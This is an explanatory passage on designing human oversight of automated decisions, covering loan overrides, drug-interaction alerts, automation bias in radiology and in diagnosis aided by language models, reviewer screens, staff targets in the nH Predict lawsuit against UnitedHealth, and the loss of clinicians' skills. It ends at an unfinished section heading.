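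The 0.5% is a rough estimate because Chen and colleagues had to calculate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms. Even for applicants the AI would have refused, they used the amount and interest rate it had suggested alongside the refusal, so the figure doesn't show whether overriding the refusals was a good idea. The data also leave out everyone the officers turned down. Limits on how far officers could raise a loan might have prevented some of the worst losses, but they would also have reduced profit in other cases, since increases in the amount tended to raise it.

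Overrides work better when loan evaluators use them selectively. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment with loan evaluators using an already highly accurate algorithm. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators improved decisions by correcting a small number of errors, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind a recommendation did not override it much more often, but they chose better cases to override. They wrongly refused fewer applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

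### Discretion and differences between groups

An officer's discretion can correct an unfair score or add a new bias. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared US lenders' decisions with those of automated systems that do not use race. The systems approved minority applicants less often because these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. These and other recorded risks explained most of the racial difference in lenders' refusal rates. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risks missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of it.

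Individual officers can treat applicants differently even when the average gap is small. Research described on the World Bank's finance blog found that minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be refused when a minority loan officer handled the application rather than a white one. For Asian applicants with an Asian officer, the difference was 4.2%. Giving officers' judgement more weight makes the decision depend more on which officer handles the application.

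More information can sometimes reduce this problem. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*, 2025) found that evaluators given both extensive information and machine-generated explanations made more accurate decisions with less gender bias. A lender can look for bias in its own records by comparing how often each officer overrides approvals and refusals for similar applicants from different groups. The total number of overrides isn't enough, because an officer who approves ten men the system refused and refuses ten women it approved has the same total as one who does the reverse.

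### When software can block a clinician

In hospitals, software often checks people's decisions, such as by warning a doctor who orders a dangerous dose or combination of drugs. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes between soft stops, which only display a warning, and hard stops, which block the order. A "nearly hard" stop blocks the order unless the doctor completes a deliberately inconvenient step to confirm that it is necessary. By these definitions, the pop-up that the Citigroup trader dismissed was a soft stop.

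Clinicians override many soft stops. They ignore many warnings, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet. A hospital with a 90% override rate may have careless doctors or a system that produces too many pointless alerts. A stronger block would make the second problem worse.

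From August 2006 to February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at two Philadelphia hospitals. Taking both drugs can cause serious bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new block or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, a blocked doctor had to phone the pharmacy to continue.

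| | Nearly hard stop | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician went ahead | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |
| Patients with a known harmful delay or risk of one | 4 | None reported |

The block changed prescribing far more than the usual procedure did. But it also delayed urgent treatment for four patients, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The university's review board stopped the trial early. The board had at first refused to allow the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

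Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have stopped an order, so the block prevented roughly 85 more orders. Whether preventing them was worth four delays depends on how many would have led to bleeding, which the prescribing figures don't show.

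The condition for using a block is a simpler form of the earlier one for reviews:

q × B > (1 − q) × D

Here *q* is the share of blocked orders that are really mistakes, *B* is the harm avoided by stopping a mistaken order, and *D* is the harm done by delaying a correct one. If *B* is ten times *D*, the block is worthwhile when more than about 9% of the blocked orders are mistakes. If *B* and *D* are equal, more than 50% must be mistakes. A dose that no patient could survive justifies a hard stop, because nobody has a good reason to order it. The warfarin combination does not justify one, because some patients need both drugs.

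The evidence on medication alerts is weaker than their wide use might suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomised trials had properly concealed which group the next participant would join. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts instead of making them harder to dismiss. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Chazard, Boudry and colleagues, 2021) used past patients' records to work on automatic filtering of alerts for warfarin and similar drugs. A hospital that still wants a nearly hard stop for the most dangerous drug combinations should make sure that a pharmacist can be reached by phone overnight.

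## Presenting a case so that the reviewer can find errors

A reviewer with full authority to override the software still has to notice when it is wrong. What the reviewer notices depends heavily on which facts the screen shows, the order in which it shows them, and how easily the reviewer can reach the original documents.

### How an error gets past a reviewer

Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing a loan because it has counted someone else's debt as the applicant's. The loan officer opens the case, sees "refuse" at the top, reads a summary that includes the debt, and agrees.

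A loan officer has a few minutes to review a file with perhaps forty facts in it, so some go unchecked, and a large debt that should be questioned looks like any other entry. The officer also reads the system's recommendation, "refuse", first. This anchors the rest of the reading, so the debt looks like a good reason for the refusal instead of a possible error.

Errors are also rare. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the officer reviews 50 a day, more than a third of working days contain no errors. Checking nearly always confirms the software's answer, so after a few months even a conscientious officer may check less.

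Finally, the officer may have nothing to check the debt against. The summary and the score come from the same credit file, so they match even if the file is wrong. Only the original entry shows an address where the applicant has never lived.

These problems compound. Suppose the officer opens the original entry in 70% of such cases, spots the wrong address in 80% of those, and is confident enough to override the software in 75% of those. The officer then catches 42% of the errors. If the screen has no link to the original entry, even a careful officer catches none of them.

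### Automation bias and its opposite

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, as the loan officer did, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes start to reject its correct output too.

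Dratsch and colleagues tested errors of commission in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings from a simulated AI system that they believed was a real new product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
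|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the literature review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without suggestions. The 60-point drop among the least experienced therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones.

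*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the software reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% normal without the software but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and in the mammography experiment they clearly weren't.

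Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because a false mark gives the reader something to dispute. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, warns about undue rejection as well as automation bias. The radiologists who gave an AI's evidence only about a quarter of its proper weight are one example of undue rejection. Another comes from an experiment in which about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab reported that they largely ignored the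 advice (2024) and were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one (2025).

These professionals were sceptical but not selective. Being selective would have been hard, since discrimination shows up in a comparison of many applicants and seldom in a single file. Clinicians face the same problem. Sánchez cites a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independently evaluated it. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, but staff couldn't judge its overall performance because they saw one patient at a time.

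A screen that only makes reviewers more suspicious can increase the total number of errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of these and wrongly reverse 19 correct ones, which leaves 49 errors. After a stern warning about the software, they catch 30 but wrongly reverse 57, which leaves 77.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations.

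People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One group of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

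| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. They didn't test this directly, and results varied greatly between experiments, many of which used students or people recruited online. If they are right, improving the screen can give only limited help to a reviewer who is weak at the task.

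### Doctors and faulty language models

Most of this evidence predates the wide use of language models, which give fluent written advice instead of a score or a mark on an image. Wrong advice also did harm in later trials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did harm only on those three cases, they lowered scores there by an average of about 28 points.

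All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course didn't prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Agreement with a wrong answer isn't always automation bias, because people may make the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a simulation in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. With live AI suggestions, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations, but doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same mistake in 38.8%.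 The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about 70% of the matching errors would probably have happened without the suggestion.

With language models too, physicians and AI together have done worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 physicians with and without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the later trial with a customised GPT-4, physicians improved considerably but still scored below the AI.

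Better models make wrong advice rarer, but a reviewer who sees an error once a month instead of once a day will probably be less ready for it. The faulty-advice trial didn't test this, because half of the cases contained an error.

### Source evidence before the score

The strongest field evidence for giving reviewers the original information comes from child protection, not medicine or finance. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault sometimes made it show the wrong score.

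The workers often compensated for the fault without knowing about it. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have had good reasons for their choices.

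The workers had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had experience doing the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three helped, though they couldn't test each separately. The software didn't display the facts behind its score. If it had, the workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the wrong facts and stopped looking at the records. A designer can avoid that risk by putting each extracted fact next to its source.

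Making AI output easy to check matters more as tasks get harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify. A radiologist can look at a highlighted spot in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis can take as long as making one.

### Showing how uncertain the software is

Dratsch suggested in an article from RSNA that software could reduce automation bias by showing the probability of each output. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but a more recent trial had better results.

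Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

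The rating for each case was the average of ratings from three other language models, so it gave the physicians a partly independent second opinion. It may have worked unusually well, because the researchers had planted the errors in one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. In practice, something like a misleading test result could lead all the models to the same error. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

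A confidence figure is useful only if it differs between right and wrong answers. The brain-scan model was on average 97% confident in both true and false findings, so displaying its confidence prominently would have done harm. Organisations should use their own records to show how often the software has been wrong in similar cases, in words such as "12 of the last 100 refusals like this contained an error".

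### Explanations and reasons against the recommendation

Explanations often don't expose bad reasoning, even though they are supposed to. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a normal model and others from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

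Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Sánchez adds that many explanation methods only approximate how the model reached its answer, so a convincing explanation can raise trust without helping anyone spot errors.

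Simple performance information can work as well as an explanation. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received AI advice with either the model's performance figures or one of two kinds of explanation. Sensitivity was between 60% and 62% in all three groups.

Written explanations from language models may be more useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested three formats with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. A fourth group worked without AI.

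| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's main answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

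Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors to recognise errors. The last column supports this only when the step-by-step format is compared with the ranked list, since radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis resisted wrong answers about as well. Some of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it had to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but each format produced only a handful of wrong answers to compare.

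The ranked list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors learn to consider alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. Showing arguments against a recommendation is a popular idea, but a list of other possible answers is probably the wrong way to do it. It may be better to show specific facts that don't fit the recommendation, such as "pay has risen 20% since this credit report", because the reviewer can check them. The evidence for this is indirect, so a lender should test it before relying on it.

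### Provisional judgements and warnings

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Usually, the reviewer records a provisional judgement before seeing the software's output, as in the order-of-reading trials. To limit the extra work, a hospital or lender could ask only for one choice and the fact that decided it.

Software could also ask reviewers to watch for its influence on them, but people seem to be poor judges of that influence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from AI than students whose accuracy didn't change, so students couldn't tell from feeling influenced whether AI had made them more or less accurate.

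Warnings should describe the software's known faults and appear only on the cases they concern. A warning such as "This software has misread payslips from this employer" shows the reviewer what to check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every case and gives no reason to check one more closely than another. Each warning needs an expiry date, because reviewers will learn to ignore warnings about faults that the supplier has already fixed.

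### Twelve considerations from work psychology

The design of the screen also affects whether reviewers stay interested in the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with twelve people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Most started to regrade everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The participants then designed screens on paper that would have made the job better.

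Faas and colleagues combined the results with SMART, a model of what makes work satisfying, to produce twelve considerations. The examples from lending are only illustrations.

| Quality of the work | Considerations | Possible use for loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful contribution | Mixed types of case; a separate list of borderline refusals |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | Accuracy by type of application; a clear task; news of how past overrides turned out |
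| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | A folder for cases to revisit; ways to sort the queue |
| Relational | Relationships with colleagues, with affected people and with the AI | A way to share odd cases; helpful notes to applicants; no human-like character that invites too much trust |
| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | A realistic daily target; a clear division between the officer's work and the software's |

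The considerations can conflict with other requirements. Some groups removed the "accept" button for individual tests so that people would stop regrading each one. A Californian insurer couldn't do that with medical denials, because a clinician must decide every one. Letting reviewers choose which cases to check makes the job more satisfying, but they might skip the random sample that reveals unexpected errors. Faas and colleagues didn't test whether their designs help people find more errors, so their list is best used to spot reasons a reviewer might lose interest.

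### A screen for a loan officer

Suppose someone applies for a $10,000 loan. The software gives the application a score of 570 and recommends refusal, since the lender's threshold is 620. It has misread monthly pay of $3,900 as $3,090, and it has counted a $7,400 debt that belongs to another person with the same name. The officer could see the case in this order:

| Step | What the screen shows | What the officer can detect |
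|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and the applicant's own comments, marked "not used in the score" | Circumstances the software didn't consider, such as a new job |
| 2 | Each figure the software extracted, beside an image of the original document | A misread payslip |
| 3 | Debts, with the name, address and date on each record | A debt that is someone else's or already repaid |
| 4 | Missing and outdated documents | A score that relies on a guess |
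| 5 | A question: full loan, smaller loan, no loan or can't tell, and which fact decides it? | A difference between the officer's reading and the software's |
| 6 | The recommendation, the score and the error rate that audits found in similar cases | A borderline case, or a type of case the software handles badly |
| 7 | The facts that raised and lowered the score most, with a way to correct them and recalculate | An error big enough to change the decision |
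| 8 | A warning, if the case matches a known fault | A fault that officers have seen before |

The officer sees the wrong pay at step 2 and the unfamiliar address at step 3. At step 5, the officer chooses the full loan. When the recommendation to refuse appears, the officer corrects the pay, and the score rises to 590. Without the debt, the score would be 640, enough for approval. Because the debt could belong to someone else with the same name, the officer compares dates of birth and previous addresses before removing it.

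The screen ends with the five responses the officer needs: approve, reject, offer less, ask for a document, or stop similar cases and report a fault. None is selected in advance. In this case, the officer approves the loan and reports the payslip error, which may affect other applicants. The officer must also give a reason from the file, because "the score was low" would only repeat the software's answer.

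Hiding the recommendation until step 6 works only if the officer can't guess it. If the software sends officers only proposed refusals, they know the recommendation before they open the file. The lender can mix in some proposed approvals, which it should be sampling anyway. The error rate in step 6 should also be labeled as covering only errors that audits can find, such as misread documents, because audits can't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

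An insurer's doctor could review a proposed denial in the same order, with clinical notes in place of payslips and the coverage rule in place of the score threshold. Showing each diagnosis code beside the note it came from would let the doctor catch many coding errors that can't be detected from the code alone.

A screen like this takes longer to use. Suppose it raises the share of errors that officers catch from 60% to 75%, adds $5 to the cost of each review, and doesn't change how often officers reverse correct decisions. If each wrong decision costs $2,000, as in the earlier lending example, the screen saves more than it costs when the software is wrong in more than about 1.7% of the cases officers review.

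## Arranging staff, incentives and responsibility

Loan officers who must clear 100 files a day and lose part of their bonus for slow work will skip the original documents, however clearly the review screen displays them. Researchers who study sociotechnical systems treat the officers, software, targets, training and reporting lines as one system that produces good or bad oversight. The idea dates from 1951, when Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described how mechanisation had broken up small, self-organising teams in British coal mines, with disappointing results for output and the miners' health.

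### What automation leaves for people to do

A company usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed this out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Automation handles the routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

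People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Taking over from the system requires skills that fade without use, and operators need them when something unusual has gone wrong. An automated plant could rely for years on the skills of its first operators, who had learned the work by hand, but their successors would never acquire those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

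When an insurer lets software approve routine requests, its newly hired doctors see only the requests that the software has marked as doubtful. They have little to compare these with, whereas experienced doctors remember what an ordinary request looks like.

### How a claims department drifts towards danger

The engineer Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take more risk. He described six layers: government, regulators, the company, its managers, its staff and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down, and reports on what is happening should pass back up. People in each layer make sensible decisions about their own problems, often without seeing how those decisions combine.

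Three boundaries limit the work: the point where the company loses too much money, the point where staff have more work than they can bear, and the point where accidents happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and staff find easier ways to work to stay away from the second. Both push the work towards the third boundary, which is usually the hardest to see.

Suppose an insurer has doctors review every denial that its software proposes. Ten doctors each spend six hours a day on 300 proposed denials, which gives them 12 minutes per case, enough to read the records. The department might then drift as follows:

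1. The policy team tightens a coverage rule, and the software starts to propose 480 denials a day. The team doesn't manage the doctors and never hears about their workload.
2. The finance director leaves two vacancies unfilled to meet a budget. Eight doctors now have six minutes per case.
3. The department manager, who has to meet a legal deadline for decisions, sets a target of ten cases an hour.
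4. The doctors start to read the software's summary instead of the records, because it is the only way to finish.
5. Decisions go out on time and cost less, so senior managers conclude that the department has become more efficient.

The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of the proposed denials are wrong, that halving the review time halves the share of errors the doctors catch, and that patients appeal 12% of the wrong denials.

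| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials | 300 | 480 |
| Minutes per case | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong proposals | 15 | 24 |
| Share of errors that doctors catch | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong denials issued | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Wrong denials almost triple, but the appeals staff see only about one extra case a day, weeks later and in a different department.

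Rasmussen thought organisations should make the boundary visible instead of just urging people to be careful. If a second doctor rechecks a random sample of denials, that doctor should report errors to someone who isn't responsible for costs. The insurer could also decide in advance what to do when there are more cases than the doctors can read. If it commits to hiring temporary reviewers or paying the smaller claims, the shortage of reviewers costs it money. Without such a commitment, patients' claims get worse reviews.

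The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed these ideas into a method of analysis in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, such as "no denial unless a doctor has read the records". The analyst asks whether each person who could have enforced it failed to act, did something harmful, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. In the example, the finance director cut staff without checking the effect on reading time, and the manager had figures for speed but not for how often doctors opened the records. Investigators who looked only at the doctor who missed a diagnosis would find neither problem.

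Rasmussen and Leveson developed their models for disasters such as ferry sinkings and chemical accidents, which lead to public investigations. Wrong denials harm people one at a time, and usually nobody investigates. Neither model predicts when a department will cross the boundary, so the insurer still has to measure its errors.

### Targets for staff: the nH Predict lawsuit

Staff targets are central to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage patients who have left hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation, and uses software called nH Predict. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used this software in place of doctors to cut off payment for care.

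The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover and where they will go next. The plaintiffs largely agree, and say that it compares each patient with a database of six million others.

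The plaintiffs and the company disagree about what managers told staff to do with the predictions. The plaintiffs allege that employees had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that the company disciplined and dismissed those who deviated, even if a patient needed more care. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, an employee could let one patient stay three days longer than predicted only if other patients left about three days early in total.

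These allegations draw on an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to stop payments "in lockstep" with the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. Potter, a critic of insurers, writes that naviHealth's internal documents showed the 1% target for 2023. UnitedHealth denied the allegations about the target and the discipline in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025).

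UnitedHealth says people make the decisions. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, doctors who decide from the patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict.

Even if this is accurate, the software could affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the predictions to help schedule checks on whether a patient still needs the facility, although the coordinator has the final say on the schedule. A prediction of a shorter stay could therefore lead to an earlier check and an earlier chance of denial. If coordinators also had a target for length of stay, they would have a reason to refer a borderline case to a medical director instead of approving it. The director could judge every referred case independently and never see that the target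 had affected which cases coordinators referred.

The plaintiffs base the "90% error rate" often quoted from the lawsuit on the share of appeals that succeeded, so it isn't the software's error rate and, like the earlier Medicare Advantage figure, doesn't describe denials in general. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source is a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different type of insurance.

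Official figures suggest a problem with insurers' denials of care that may have little to do with the algorithm. In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers studied denied 12% of requests, patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned* (2026). *ICYMI*, from the nursing-home trade association AHCA/NCAL, adds that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

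UnitedHealth says that its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny admissions, and that coordinators stopped using it in admission reviews in May 2023. If so, the software can't explain the reversals a year later, and removing it wouldn't prevent them. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because it adopted both together, the increase doesn't show which of them caused it.

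No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In February 2025 the court hearing the lawsuit dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth kept its contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also produce its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, but not the source code. The staff records are probably more useful than the code in a dispute about oversight.

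The court let UnitedHealth amend its answer on 1 September 2026, according to a *Minute Entry* (2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court asked both sides in September to propose new ones.

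An insurer can use predicted stays to plan home care without using them to judge its staff. It could assess coordinators on whether they complete reviews on time and whether an auditor who doesn't see the prediction agrees with their decisions. The auditor should check approvals as well as referrals, since a coordinator who approves everything isn't reviewing cases properly either. The medical directors should report to someone who isn't responsible for savings.

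### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Evidence that doctors lose skills through using AI comes mainly from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covers colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen. After that, the appointment date determined whether the doctor used it.

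Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
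| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex.

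The doctors may have come to rely on the software's marks and searched less carefully without them. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed at the same time. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the original rate without it, which could mean the later patients had fewer adenomas or the software only partly made up for a loss of skill. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure both groups' detection rates without it.

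The obvious remedy is to practise without the tool. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

The Polish results suggest that practice alone may not be enough. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than most hospitals would plan, yet their detection rate fell. If they did lose skill, they may also have needed feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Unaided practice on patients also raises an ethical problem if the software helps to find disease.

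Recorded cases avoid both problems. A hospital could have doctors mark polyps on videos, then show them what they missed. A bank could give each loan officer ten old applications a week with the score hidden, then tell the officer whether the borrowers repaid. At six minutes per application, this would take an hour a week. The bank would have to use loans it had approved, so officers would get no practice on the kind of applicant it refuses. Trainees need more of this training than experienced staff, because they may never have learned to do the work unaided.

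### Who takes the blame

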